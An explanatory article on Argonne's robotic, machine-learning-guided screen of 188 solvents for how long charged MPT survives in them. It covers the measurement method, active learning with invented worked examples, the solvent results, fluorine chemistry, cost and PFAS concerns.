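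With two readers, the line could handle 768 samples a week, or two full plates, which implies that each plate could stay in its reader for about a week. At an average of 32 experiments per solvent, one plate could cover about a dozen solvents at several concentrations, with some repeats.

The campaign took five months, although the line could run 6,000 experiments in about eight weeks at full capacity. The team did not have both readers from the beginning, but Robertson and colleagues report that sourcing chemicals, rather than measurement, eventually limited the pace.

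### From fading colour to half-life

The reader compares the light that enters a well with the light that leaves it. Absorbance, A, is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. If a tenth of the light gets through, the absorbance is 1, and if a hundredth gets through, it is 2. For a dilute solution, the Beer–Lambert law relates this number to the concentration:

A = ε × c × l,

where c is the concentration of the coloured molecule, l is the distance that the light travels through the liquid and ε is a constant for that molecule at a given wavelength. If ε and l stay the same, a 20% fall in absorbance means that 20% of the coloured molecules have gone. The chemists don't need to know ε to find a half-life, because only the ratio between readings matters.

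The law becomes less accurate when a solution is too dark. Kaur and colleagues saw this happen at absorbances of about 1.4 to 2.0 and analysed only peaks at 1.5 or below, where at least 3% of the light gets through. To stay in this range, they shortened the light's path for their more concentrated solutions by using a cuvette one millimetre thick instead of the usual ten. They could also choose another wavelength. Charged phenothiazines absorb most strongly near 515 nanometres, in the green, and more weakly near 695, 770 and 860 nanometres, so more concentrated solutions can be measured at the weaker peaks.

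In a plate reader, light passes vertically through the well, so l is the depth of the liquid. If some solvent evaporates, the remaining solution becomes more concentrated but also shallower, and in a straight-sided well the two changes cancel in the absorbance reading. In a cuvette, light passes sideways, so evaporation makes the solution look darker and hides part of the decay. Evaporation could still affect plate-reader results, because a more concentrated mixture may react at a different rate.

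If each charged molecule has the same chance of reacting in every hour, the absorbance falls exponentially:

A(t) = A₀ × exp(−kt).

Here A₀ is the absorbance at the start, t is the time and k is the rate constant, the fraction lost per hour when the loss is small. Setting A(t) to half of A₀ gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 2 ÷ k ≈ 0.693 ÷ k.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the absorbance of a well falls from 1.00 to 0.80 in 48 hours. Then

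k = ln(1.00 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 48 = 0.223 ÷ 48 = 0.00465 per hour,

and the half-life is 0.693 ÷ 0.00465, or about 149 hours. The chemists would have an estimate after two days instead of having to wait more than six for half of the colour to disappear.

The equations also show that such an extrapolation becomes less precise as the half-life grows. Suppose a plate stays in the reader for one week, and the absorbance starts at 1.00 but could be wrong by 0.01 at the end. A sample with a half-life of 500 hours would end the week at 0.79, and the error would put its half-life anywhere from about 474 to 528 hours. A sample with a half-life of 5,000 hours would end at 0.98, and the same error would put its half-life anywhere from about 3,500 to 8,900 hours. A week is therefore long enough to rank ordinary solvents but not to measure an excellent one precisely. Fitting a curve to many readings reduces the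 effect of random errors, but not of errors that push all the later readings in the same direction.

Taking many readings also helps to expose impurities. A trace impurity that reacts quickly is soon used up, so the colour fades fast at first and then more slowly. Two readings cannot show this change, because any two points fit an exponential curve, but repeated readings of each well show when the fast loss ends.

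### Why the tests began with small amounts of solvent

The Argonne team began by dissolving charged MPT in acetonitrile mixtures that contained only a little of the test solvent, rather than in the undiluted solvent. This kept most of the liquid the same from well to well, so differences in the decay were easier to trace to the added solvent. It also slowed the fastest reactions, because in an undiluted reactive solvent the colour might fade before the robot finished filling the plate.

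A simple model shows how such a mixture can reveal the added solvent's own reaction rate. Even a small dose contains far more solvent molecules than charged ones. In a mixture with 0.5 moles of test solvent and one millimole of charged MPT per litre, the ratio is 500 to 1, so the reaction hardly changes the amount of solvent. If the two solvents react with charged MPT independently, their contributions add up:

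k(mixture) = (1 − φ) × k(acetonitrile) + φ × k(test solvent),

where φ is the test solvent's share of the volume and each k on the right is the rate constant in the pure solvent. The control wells supply the value for acetonitrile, which leaves only one unknown.

Continuing the invented example, suppose the well with a half-life of 149 hours contained 5% test solvent, and the half-life in the acetonitrile controls was 500 hours. The rate constants are 0.00465 per hour for the mixture and 0.00139 per hour for acetonitrile. The equation gives about 0.067 per hour for the test solvent, or a half-life of about 10 hours in the pure liquid. Chemists can check the model by trying several doses. If the contributions are independent, the rate constant rises linearly with the dose. The team's first plates contained varying amounts of the added substances.

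The model can fail if the added solvent changes how acetonitrile surrounds the charged molecules, or if the slow step of the reaction involves two radical cations. Impurities can also make a harmless solvent seem to perform very badly in the first hours. If 0.1% of the molecules in the test solvent are a reactive impurity, a mixture with 0.5 moles of that solvent per litre contains 0.5 millimoles of impurity per litre, enough to discharge half of the MPT in a one-millimolar solution. The chemists had some protection against this, since Canter lists purity among the criteria for choosing candidates.

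A more basic limitation of small doses is that they are almost useless for finding excellent solvents, though they work well for detecting bad ones. If a solvent were twice as stable as acetonitrile, replacing 5% of the acetonitrile with it would lengthen the half-life by less than 3%. Even a solvent that never reacted would lengthen it by only about 5%, because the other 95% of the liquid would still react as before. Ordinary experimental errors can easily hide differences that small.

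The team therefore needed another round of tests. Argonne says it retested the slower-reacting solvents from the first round at high concentrations, with and without a liquid salt. The test solvent was the main component or the only solvent in these mixtures, so the tests could show the full size of any real advantage over acetonitrile. But the robots now had to handle hundreds of wells of concentrated organic solvent, often in equipment designed for water.

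### Dissolving plates, sticky salts and dew

Many microplates are made of polystyrene, the plastic in foam cups. It works for biologists, who mostly use water, but organic solvents can dissolve it. Before the screen, the chemists tested several battery-related solvents in two kinds of plate. In a polystyrene plate with a glass bottom, a well containing methyl isobutyl ketone, a solvent used in paints, turned black almost at once. Several other wells turned black over the next ten days, including one containing ethyl methyl carbonate, which is among the most common solvents in lithium-ion batteries.

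The other plate was made of cyclic olefin copolymer, a clear plastic that lets through more ultraviolet light than polystyrene. It did better, but two fluorinated solvents turned cloudy in it within ten minutes, and by the next day the ketone appeared to have dissolved some of the plastic. One of the cloudy solvents was methyl 2,2,2-trifluoroethyl carbonate, which was a problem for the screen because two of the three solvents that clearly beat acetonitrile turned out to be fluorinated carbonates. Cloudiness scatters light, which a plate reader can record as absorption, and dissolved plastic might also react with the charged molecules.

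Acetonitrile did not visibly harm the copolymer, so the team used copolymer plates for the small-dose tests and assumed that any damage from the added solvents would be slower than the reactions being measured. This assumption is reasonable for a solvent that destroys the charge within hours. It is less certain for a stable one that sits in the plate for days, although the acetonitrile would have diluted it heavily. For the high-concentration tests, the chemists switched to glass-coated plates. These solved the problem, but Robertson and colleagues doubt that they would be affordable for a long campaign.

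The supporting salt had to be a liquid because the liquid-handling robot could not dispense solids. Most salts are solid, so the team used an ionic liquid, a salt that is molten at or near room temperature. Ionic liquids are thick and sticky, so a pipette working at normal speed may draw up too little and may not empty completely. The chemists picked the least viscous ionic liquids they could and changed the flow rates by a factor of about ten. The right flow rate also depended on the size of the pipette tip.

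The team also tried two well shapes. The polypropylene plates had square wells that hold 112 microlitres each, and the copolymer plates had narrow, chimney-shaped wells that hold 82. The narrow wells left the robot little room for error. In one run, the robot was misaligned and lifted the whole plate, carrying it along when it went to fetch more liquid. The team still kept the narrow wells, because the square ones made another problem much worse, and checked the robot's alignment carefully.

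That other problem was condensation. In one test, charged molecules in acetonitrile left droplets on the plate's seal within two hours. The light had to pass through these droplets, and reflections inside them shifted the measured spectra up or down. The chemists called the effect "rainbowing" after the look of the distorted curves. The shifts were unpredictable, so they could not subtract the same amount from every reading. Shaking the plate between readings helped, as did using less volatile solvents, which formed fewer large drops. But Robertson and colleagues credit the main improvement to a new data-processing method that compensated for the shifts, which they published with the full study in 2025.

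An uncorrected shift would distort the results most for highly stable samples, which are the ones the search is meant to find. In the invented example above, a droplet that falsely lowered the 48-hour reading by 0.05 would cut the calculated half-life from 149 to 116 hours. The same error would cut a true half-life of 500 hours to about 274. Acetonitrile is more prone to this error than many of the solvents compared with it because it evaporates easily, and since it is the baseline, its errors affect every comparison. If dew made acetonitrile look less stable than it is, an ordinary solvent could appear to be more stable than acetonitrile.

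## How machine learning chose which solvents to test

Testing all 540 candidates on Argonne's list, at 32 wells per solvent, would have filled about 17,000 wells and occupied both plate readers for more than five months. It would also have required buying many more chemicals, since the laboratory's shared stock lacked more than half of those Robertson and colleagues used. Each solvent that software could rule out in advance saved a purchase and some manual work as well as the measurements.

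### Where the 540 candidates came from

According to Canter, most of the candidates came from an electrolyte database and the rest from solvent handbooks. Argonne National Laboratory also mentions industrial solvent lists and commercial catalogues. A candidate had to be commercially available and pure enough. Its functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts, also had to seem compatible with the test.

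The chemists left out amines and halogenated solvents because they were likely to be reactive and raised environmental concerns. An amine has a nitrogen atom that gives up an electron fairly easily, so charged MPT would probably take that electron and become neutral. Many of the candidates contained fluorine, which is also a halogen, so the exclusion presumably applied only to chlorine, bromine and iodine.

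The remaining candidates fell into at least eleven classes, including ethers, carbonates and molecules with sulphur, boron or phosphorus groups. The team eventually tested 188 solvents, an average of at most 17 per class, and a model used the results to predict how the others would behave. The model could only rank the existing candidates, so the search could not have found a good solvent that nobody sells or that the chemists had wrongly expected to react.

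Testing then narrowed the list, first with small doses and then, for the slower-reacting solvents, at high concentration. Canter mentions three steps, perhaps counting the high-concentration tests with and without salt as separate steps. A model fitted to the small-dose results would be better at ruling out solvents than at identifying the most stable one.

### How many solvents the team tested

The published counts differ, partly because they come from different points in the campaign:

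| Account | Candidates | Solvents tested | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues, December 2024 | Over 500 | 20%, or about 100 | Over 2,500 |
| Canter, on the full study | Over 540 | 188, or 35% | Over 6,000 |
| Robertson and colleagues, June 2026 | Not given | "About 150 chemicals" | Not given |

The first two rows are consistent. By December 2024 the robots had run 2,500 experiments under 300 conditions, which is about three conditions per solvent and eight wells per condition. The rest of the campaign added nearly 90 solvents and about 3,500 experiments, or about 40 experiments per new solvent, compared with 25 before. Retesting the slower solvents at high concentration would explain the increase.

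The figure of 150 is harder to explain. Robertson and colleagues use it for chemicals that they had to source and remove air from, so it may leave out some that were already prepared, or it may just be a rough number. The figure of 188 is more exact and matches Argonne's statement that the team sampled a third of the list. The highlights box of Canter's article says all 540 candidates were tested, but the article itself gives 188.

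### How active learning works

Active learning is a procedure in which a model fitted to the results so far chooses the next experiments. In general, it works like this:

1. Chemists choose descriptors for the candidates, such as molecular weight and polarity.
2. They measure a few candidates, often picked at random.
3. Software fits a model that links the descriptions to the measurements.
4. The model predicts the result for every untested candidate and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
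5. A selection rule turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the candidates with the highest scores form the next batch.
6. The robots measure the batch, and the software refits the model with the new results.

The cycle then repeats from step 4. At Argonne, the decay rates the robots measured went into what Robertson and colleagues call "adaptive sampling methods", and "metamodels", which are quick mathematical stand-ins for slow experiments, predicted how reactive the other solvents would be. Robertson and colleagues don't specify the type of model, the descriptors or the selection rule in their 2024 presentation or their 2026 account of the laboratory. The steps above therefore describe the general scheme, and Argonne's version may have differed.

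A similar search, which Robertson also worked on, shows what the formulas can look like. Noh, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *An integrated high-throughput robotic platform and active learning approach for accelerated discovery*, used a Gaussian process, a model that makes predictions from similarity. If a candidate resembles tested solvents, its prediction is close to their results and the uncertainty is small. If it resembles none of them, the prediction falls back towards the overall average, with a large uncertainty. Apart from a term for measurement noise, they calculated similarity as

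similarity = (1 + √3 × d ÷ L) × exp(−√3 × d ÷ L),

where d is the distance between two candidates' descriptions and L is the length scale, which sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The software estimates L from the data. Identical descriptions have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0.

Their selection rule was expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

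expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (m − b) ÷ s.

Here m is the predicted value, s is its uncertainty (one standard deviation) and b is the best value so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. Noh and colleagues also subtracted 0.01 from m − b to adjust the balance between following up good results and exploring unfamiliar candidates.

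### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose the best solvent so far has a half-life of 500 hours, and three candidates remain: a carbonate that closely resembles a solvent that did well, an ether that resembles several that did badly, and a phosphate unlike anything tested so far. With no similar solvents to go on, the model predicts the average for the phosphate. The model works with base-10 logarithms of the half-lives, so a doubling counts the same whether the half-life is short or long.

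| Candidate | Predicted half-life, hours | Range within one standard deviation, hours | Chance of beating 500 hours | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonate | 400 | 320–500 | 16% | 0.008 |
| Phosphate | 200 | 50–790 | 25% | 0.091 |
| Ether | 32 | 16–63 | Below 0.01% | 0.000002 |

For the phosphate, m is 2.30, b is 2.70 and s is 0.60, so z is −0.67 and

expected improvement = −0.40 × 0.252 + 0.60 × 0.319 = 0.091.

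The phosphate gets the highest score even though its predicted half-life is only half the carbonate's. The carbonate would probably come close to the record but is unlikely to beat it by much. The phosphate could turn out far worse or far better, and only the chance of it being far better adds to the score.

Now suppose the robots test the phosphate and find a half-life of only 60 hours. A second phosphate on the list had the same prediction and the same score. Its description is half a length scale away from the first, which gives a similarity of 0.78. Refitting the model with the new measurement lowers the second phosphate's predicted half-life from 200 to 78 hours and its score from 0.091 to 0.002. The carbonate now has the highest score, so the robots can test it next and skip the second phosphate.

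In a real search, robots usually test solvents in batches, which reduces the number of experiments the software can avoid. One Argonne plate held about a dozen solvents. If the software had picked the dozen with the highest scores, both phosphates would have gone on the same plate, and the result for the first would have come too late to avoid testing the second. Choosing a varied batch prevents some of this duplication.

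### Two earlier robotic searches

Noh and colleagues wanted to know which solvents dissolve the most 2,1,3-benzothiadiazole, an anolyte redoxmer. Their candidates were 22 pure solvents and the 2,079 mixtures possible by pairing them at nine ratios, or 2,101 in all. A robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory prepared saturated solutions and let them settle for eight hours. Nuclear magnetic resonance then showed how much had dissolved. A run of 42 samples took about 27 hours, or 39 minutes per sample, compared with 525 minutes for a chemist working by hand on one sample at a time.

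The model used 11 descriptors of the solvent and the dissolved molecule. The chemists fitted it to 58 measurements and then tested it on 40 new mixtures, chosen to be as varied as possible. Its average error rose from 0.29 moles per litre on the original data to 0.55 on the new mixtures. The model was still accurate enough to be useful, since the highest solubilities exceeded 6 moles per litre.

Before using the model on the full list, the researchers checked whether it could find the best solvent faster than random selection. They took the 98 mixtures and pure solvents they had already measured and hid all but five randomly chosen results from the software. Over 100 repeats with different starting sets, the guided search needed an average of 17 further picks to find the best of the 98, while random selection needed about 50. The number of picks varied widely, with a standard deviation of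 11 for the guided search and 27 for the random one. The acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a random search needs divided by the number a guided search needs, was therefore about three.

In the real search, the team tested three batches of 40 mixtures and found 18 that dissolved more than 6.20 moles per litre. The best reached 6.50, which is 4% higher than the best solvent in the starting data, at 6.25. By then the team had measured 218 candidates. They summarise this as under 10% of the list, although 218 out of 2,101 is 10.4%.

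Dave, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning*, looked for a lithium-ion electrolyte that conducts well enough for fast charging. Clio, their robot at Carnegie Mellon University, mixed three common carbonate solvents with one lithium salt, whose proportions could vary in more than 1,000 ways. A program called Dragonfly chose the mixtures using a Gaussian process and several selection rules, and added some random picks to widen the search.

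The search settled on the best region within 15 experiments. After 42 experiments and two working days, it had found a mixture with a conductivity of 13.7 millisiemens per centimetre, the highest yet reported for these ingredients. A standard mixture that the chemists had picked in advance reached 9.8. The chemists then tested six of the robot's mixtures in small battery cells. After fast charging, the best of these cells delivered 13% more charge than the best cell with the standard mixture.

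Dave and colleagues estimated that Clio was three times as fast overall as a graduate student. They assumed that the student would test a coarse grid of five levels for each of three variables, or 125 experiments, about three times as many as Clio ran. They also estimated, from one co-author's records of similar work, that Clio needed a third fewer working days for the same number of experiments. Together, the two savings would give a speed-up of about 4.5 times, so the threefold figure is cautious if both estimates are right. But a fixed grid is a weak baseline, because a student would normally change course after the first results.

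Both searches had an advantage that Argonne's did not. Their candidates were mostly blends of a few liquids, so a small change in the ratio usually had little effect on the result, and one measurement was a good guide to similar blends. Noh and colleagues could make all 2,101 candidates from 22 bottles, whereas nearly every new candidate at Argonne was a different molecule in its own bottle.

### Why the guided search saved only a factor of two or three

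Robertson and colleagues put the acceleration factor of the Argonne search at only 2 to 3, compared with a well-designed random trial. Such a trial might draw solvents from every chemical class to avoid spending a month on similar ethers. It is harder to beat than purely random picks or a fixed grid, so the Argonne figure is not clearly worse than the threefold savings in the two earlier searches. Robertson and colleagues do not say what result the guided and random searches had to reach.

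A rough calculation suggests that the factor could hardly have been much larger by the end. Suppose the list of 540 contained exactly three solvents that clearly beat acetonitrile, the number that the team found. A search in random order would need on average

3 × (540 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) ≈ 406

tests to find all three. The guided search needed at most 188, which gives a factor of at least 2.2. If it had found the last of the three after 140 tests, the factor would have been 2.9. There is also a simple ceiling, because testing the entire list finds everything on it. A search that has used 188 tests cannot be more than 540 ÷ 188, or 2.9, times as economical as that. After 100 tests, the ceiling was still 5.4.

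The chemists' explanation is that reactivity is hard to predict because changing a single atom can give a molecule very different properties. For example, many of the most stable solvents contained fluorine, but Canter reports that adding it to acetonitrile made the molecule much less stable. A model that had linked fluorine with stability in other classes of solvent would have mispredicted the stability of fluorinated acetonitrile.

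If similar molecules often behave differently, the fitted length scale becomes shorter. In the invented example, suppose this puts the two phosphates two length scales apart instead of half a length scale. Their similarity falls from 0.78 to 0.14. The poor result for the first phosphate then lowers the predicted half-life of the second only from 200 to 169 hours, and its score only from 0.091 to 0.072. The second phosphate still has the highest score, so the robots test it next. When measurements barely help predict the results for other candidates, a guided search is little better than a random one.

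Zhang and colleagues found that two standard descriptors explained more than 97% of the variation in the voltage at which their dialkoxyarenes lose an electron. The voltage depends closely on the molecule's electronic structure, unlike the lifetimes, for which such descriptors worked poorly. They add that data sets for related redoxmers usually contain only 10 to 50 molecules, and that most descriptors suit neutral molecules better than radical cations. The solvents in the Argonne screen were neutral, which should have made them easier to describe, but the reactions that destroyed the charge still involved radicals.

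Argonne says machine learning let the team "characterize" 540 solvents by sampling a third of them, but if one atom can greatly change a solvent's reactivity, a prediction for an untested solvent is a weak substitute for a measurement. It can still be a reason to give that solvent a lower priority. The prediction's reliability would depend on how many structurally similar solvents the robots had tested and how consistently those solvents behaved.

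### How the team decided to stop

The acceleration factor fell further as the search went on. Some of that decline would happen with any finite list, because the highest possible factor drops with every test. A successful search also uses up its best candidates early. Noh and colleagues found their best mixture in the first of three batches, within the first 40 of 120 measurements. Median solubility fell from 5.98 moles per litre in that batch to 5.88 in the second and 5.69 in the third.

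Expected improvement could in principle provide a stopping rule. The search would end when the highest score on the list is worth less than the cost of another test. This requires someone to decide how much a longer half-life is worth, and it relies on the model's uncertainty estimates, which are least reliable when reactivity changes abruptly from one molecule to the next. Robertson and colleagues note that little has been published on when an autonomous search should end.

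The team stopped while it was still finding promising systems, because they were so rare, and each took so much effort to find, that it did not think continuing was worthwhile without better methods. Better predictions could shorten the list of solvents to test, but the team would still have to order and prepare each one. Robertson and colleagues compare the decision to prospecting in a gold rush, where it is easier to start digging than to give up while an occasional nugget still appears.

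## Which solvents lasted and which did not

Only three of the 188 solvents the team tested clearly outlasted acetonitrile. Two were fluorinated carbonates, and the third was a cyclic anhydride with fluorine in place of all its hydrogen. Most of the others broke down by similar routes on contact with charged MPT, a finding Shkrob called "sobering" in Argonne National Laboratory's announcement. Switching to another class of solvent usually changed how fast the charge disappeared without removing the cause.

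### Results by class

Canter gives a lifetime in hours only for the nitriles, the family that includes acetonitrile. For the other classes, the interview and the press release establish only whether any member clearly beat acetonitrile:

| Class | Result |
|---|---|
| Nitriles | Acetonitrile and n-butyronitrile lasted more than 500 hours; most longer-chain nitriles were unstable |
| Carbonates | Two fluorinated carbonates clearly beat acetonitrile |
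| Cyclic anhydrides | One fully fluorinated anhydride clearly beat acetonitrile |
| Ethers | None clearly beat acetonitrile |
| Sulphur, boron and phosphorus compounds | None clearly beat acetonitrile |

The last two rows of the table would be the same whether an ether did almost as well as acetonitrile or destroyed the charge within an hour.

There is some chemical reason to expect carbonates to be more stable than ethers. The oxygen in an ether makes the neighbouring hydrogens easier to remove. A carbonate also has hydrogens near oxygen atoms, but its third oxygen, double-bonded to the central carbon, draws electrons away from the other two and weakens this effect. A carbonate also holds its electrons more tightly than an ether does.

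The sulphur, boron and phosphorus compounds are too varied for a comparison of class averages to mean much. A sulphide, whose sulphur is bonded only to two carbons, gives up an electron easily, while a sulphone, whose sulphur is also bonded to two oxygens, resists oxidation well. Many boron compounds lack a full set of electrons around the boron and bind to negative ions, including those of the supporting salt.

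### Two nitriles that lasted and many that did not

A nitrile is a carbon chain that ends in a carbon–nitrogen triple bond. Acetonitrile has the shortest possible chain, a single methyl group. Compared with acetonitrile, propionitrile has one extra carbon and n-butyronitrile has two.

The 500 hours in the table is a minimum, and Canter does not specify whether it refers to a half-life. If it does, charged MPT in these two solvents outlasts all eleven of the dialkoxyarenes that Zhang and colleagues measured in acetonitrile, the best of which had a half-life of 365 hours. The true figure for acetonitrile could be much higher, since Kaur and colleagues' results for the closely related MEEPT imply about 3,700 hours with the most favourable counter-ion. Acetonitrile and n-butyronitrile could therefore differ considerably even though both pass 500 hours.

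The obvious explanation for the failure of the longer chains is that they have more hydrogen atoms to lose. But longer molecules also take up more room, so a litre holds fewer of them. Densities give the following totals for some pure liquids:

| Solvent | Hydrogen atoms per molecule | Moles of solvent per litre | Moles of hydrogen atoms per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetonitrile | 3 | 19.1 | 57 |
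| n-Butyronitrile | 7 | 11.5 | 80 |
| Octanenitrile | 15 | 6.5 | 98 |
| Dimethyl carbonate | 6 | 11.9 | 71 |
| 1,2-Dimethoxyethane (an ether) | 10 | 9.6 | 96 |

If every hydrogen were equally easy to remove, charged MPT would last only 1.7 times as long in acetonitrile as in octanenitrile.

The kind of hydrogen probably matters more. Removing a hydrogen atom from a simple hydrocarbon takes about 420 kilojoules per mole at the end of the chain and about 410 in the middle. If the energy barriers differed by half that much, the middle hydrogens would react about seven times as fast. Acetonitrile has no middle hydrogens, and its triple-bonded group helps protect the three it has. This protection weakens along the chain, so a long nitrile has many hydrogens that are both easier to remove and less protected.

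By this reasoning, n-butyronitrile should have lasted less time than propionitrile, which is a smaller molecule. But Canter lists only acetonitrile and n-butyronitrile as lasting more than 500 hours, so propionitrile either didn't last that long or wasn't tested. If it was tested and didn't last that long, chain length alone cannot explain the results.

Impurities are one possible reason for such a reversal, and they matter more in an undiluted solvent than in a small dose of it. In pure n-butyronitrile, one reactive molecule in 10,000 would be enough to neutralize all the charged MPT in a one-millimolar solution.

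### Where fluorine helps and where it hurts

Robertson told Canter that the most stable solvents "were small in molecular weight, often fluorinated", and had few sites where a radical could take a hydrogen atom. The nitriles are small and have few such sites, traits that tend to go together because a small molecule rarely has many hydrogens.

Fluorine can make a solvent more stable. It can replace a hydrogen, which removes a site for attack, and the new carbon–fluorine bond is among the strongest single bonds in organic chemistry. Fluorine also pulls electrons from the rest of the molecule, which makes the solvent harder to oxidize.

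Fluorine's effect on a molecule's remaining hydrogens depends on where it is. Ethane consists of two linked carbons with three hydrogens each. Removing one hydrogen takes about 421 kilojoules per mole, but about 446 if three fluorines replace the hydrogens on the other carbon. Fluorine on the same carbon can make a hydrogen easier to remove. Removing a hydrogen from methane takes about 439 kilojoules per mole, but only about 424 from methane with one fluorine, because the fluorine shares some of its electrons with the radical left behind. With three fluorines, removing the last hydrogen takes about 445.

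These figures may explain why adding fluorine to acetonitrile made it much less stable. Acetonitrile has only one carbon that can carry fluorine, and replacing all three of its hydrogens gives trifluoroacetonitrile, a gas at room temperature. A liquid version must therefore keep at least one hydrogen on the same carbon as the fluorine, and that hydrogen's bond to the carbon is likely to be weaker. If the bond weakened by 15 kilojoules per mole, as in methane, and half of that drop carried over to the reaction's energy barrier, the reaction would run nearly twenty times as fast.

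Another possible cause is that fluorine also draws electrons from the triple-bonded carbon, which leaves that carbon more open to attack by molecules that can donate electrons, such as traces of water. Canter reports the loss of stability but gives no mechanism, so the choice between these explanations remains open.

The fully fluorinated anhydride has no carbon–hydrogen bonds, so the reaction that limits most solvents cannot take place. A radical cation could still attack the molecule elsewhere.

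All three winners contained fluorine, but how strongly this supports the fluorine rule also depends on how many of the 188 tested solvents did. If half were fluorinated, three solvents picked at random would all contain fluorine about one time in eight. If only a fifth were, that would happen less than one time in a hundred. Canter reports that "many" of the candidates were fluorinated but doesn't say what fraction, so the chemical argument for the rule is better than the statistical one.

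### The three solvents that beat acetonitrile

Neither Canter nor Argonne National Laboratory names the three best solvents or says how much longer charged MPT lasted in them, beyond calling the advantage substantial or significant. The three stood out in the high-concentration tests, which the team ran both with and without salt. It is not clear from either account whether all three did better in both conditions, which matters because a flow battery needs the salt.

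Methyl 2,2,2-trifluoroethyl carbonate, which clouded the plastic plates in the early trials, is a fluorinated carbonate, but it is not necessarily one of the two best performers, since several other fluorinated carbonates are on the market.

Robertson told Canter that the three "may not meet physical and techno-economic criteria". She did not specify the criteria, but cost is probably the most demanding one for a flow battery.

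A 2.2 V battery with 0.4 moles of redoxmer per litre needs about 42 litres of liquid on each side to store one kilowatt-hour. Each extra dollar per litre of solvent therefore adds about $42 per kilowatt-hour, even if only the positive side uses it. Fluorinated solvents generally cost far more than ordinary ones. A lithium-ion battery can use a much more expensive liquid because it needs only about a litre of electrolyte to store the same energy.

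The solvent also has to flow easily and let ions move. Acetonitrile does both very well, with a viscosity of about 0.35 millipascal-seconds, less than half that of water. *Molecular Structure Optimization of Fluorinated Ether Electrolyte* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how fluorine can affect these properties. At 20 °C, solutions of a lithium salt in four fluorinated ethers had conductivities of 0.93 to 5.74 millisiemens per centimetre, compared with 10.5 for a standard carbonate electrolyte.

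The best of the four was also the least viscous. Its viscosity was 2.15 millipascal-seconds, compared with 3.85 for the carbonate electrolyte, but it conducted only about half as well. Ma and colleagues found that many of its ions stayed together in pairs and clusters, and a pair of opposite charges carries no current. In a flow battery, low viscosity would save pumping energy, but poor conductivity would waste energy as heat in the cell. Carbonates and anhydrides may behave differently from these ethers, so the search's top solvents would need their own measurements.

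Solubility could be a problem too. Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu (2026), in *Using electrolyte solvent embeddings to guide battery electrolyte discovery*, note that adding fluorine to lithium-battery solvents tends to reduce how much salt they dissolve, raise their viscosity, or both. A flow battery's solvent must also dissolve a redoxmer. *Automation-Accelerated Electrolyte Design Mitigates Solubility Competition between Redox-Active Molecules and Supporting Salts* (2026) examines how the redoxmer 2,1,3-benzothiadiazole and a lithium salt compete for the solvent. The salt dissolves best in highly polar liquids. A solvent that doubled the redoxmer's half-life but dissolved half as much of it would double the tank volume and solvent cost for the same energy.

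The anhydride is also sensitive to moisture. Anhydrides react with water to form acids, and fluorine usually makes the reaction faster and the acid stronger. This problem does not show up in a sealed plate in a dry glovebox, but a battery with pumps, pipes and large tanks would have to keep moisture out for years.

### Environmental objections to fluorinated solvents

Many fluorinated solvents are per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which persist and accumulate in the environment. Ma and colleagues write that almost all the fluorinated solvents and diluents proposed for lithium-ion batteries may count as PFAS under the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They warn that electrolytes containing these compounds may never reach the market even if they work, and note that companies such as 3M have announced plans to reduce or end production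 of fluorinated compounds.

Under the OECD definition, a molecule is a PFAS if it has a fully fluorinated carbon, such as a carbon bonded to three fluorines. A carbonate with such a group at one end would count, but one with a single fluorine, on a carbon that also holds a hydrogen, would not. The anhydride would count unless the only fluorinated carbons in its ring share a double bond.

Ma and colleagues avoided the classification by ending their ethers in a carbon with one fluorine and two hydrogens. This makes the solvent easier to regulate, but in a flow battery it could also make the solvent easier for a radical cation to attack. In methane, replacing one hydrogen with fluorine weakens the remaining carbon–hydrogen bonds.

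n-Butyronitrile may be of more practical interest than the top performers, although it did not clearly outperform acetonitrile. It contains no fluorine and boils at about 117 °C, 35 degrees higher than acetonitrile, so it would evaporate less. But it still catches fire easily, is considerably more toxic than acetonitrile, and is less polar, which usually means it dissolves less salt.

### Could sodium-ion and lithium-metal batteries use them?

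Argonne National Laboratory suggests that the most stable solvents may work better in sodium-ion and lithium-metal batteries, which also need liquids that resist oxidation at high voltage. It reports no tests of the solvents in either type of battery.

The proposed use has some basis in existing practice. Robertson told Canter that lithium-ion and high-voltage alkali-ion batteries already use some of the best-performing solvents because they are hard to oxidize. Fluoroethylene carbonate, for example, is a common additive, and Ma and colleagues added 5% of it by weight to help form a protective layer on graphite electrodes. Solvents already used in high-voltage batteries also did well against charged MPT, which is some evidence that the screen measured a real chemical property, but their existing use makes the proposed use less novel.

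The screen was a milder test of oxidation than a high-voltage battery. MPT loses an electron at about 3.5 V versus lithium metal, while the nickel-rich positive electrode in the 4.4 V cells that Ma and colleagues built reaches about 4.5 V on the same scale. The 1 V difference adds about 96 kilojoules per mole to the driving force for oxidizing the solvent. A solvent could therefore survive for months with charged MPT and still break down at such an electrode.

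A solvent that fails against MPT could still succeed in a lithium battery. When some of the electrolyte breaks down at a solid electrode, the products can form a thin film that lets lithium ions through but keeps the rest of the liquid off the electrode, which limits further damage. In a flow battery, the charged molecules are dissolved throughout the liquid, so no film can separate them from the solvent. The best ether that Ma and colleagues made has the single-fluorine groups that might be vulnerable to a radical cation, yet their lithium-ion cells with this ether kept 76% of their capacity after 300 cycles at a one-hour charging rate. Cells with the carbonate electrolyte were down to 56% after 200 cycles.

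In a lithium metal battery, the solvent must also withstand an electrode that readily gives away electrons. *Recoverable aggregate rich liquefied gas electrolytes* (2025) reports that carbonates suit high-voltage positive electrodes but break down against lithium metal and leave a poor protective film on it, while ethers are compatible with lithium metal but oxidize too easily. Very high salt concentrations can get around this problem, and concentrated ether electrolytes have both protected lithium metal and withstood 5 V-class positive electrodes. Argonne's tests with a radical cation covered only oxidation, so they cannot show how a fluorinated carbonate would hold up against lithium metal.

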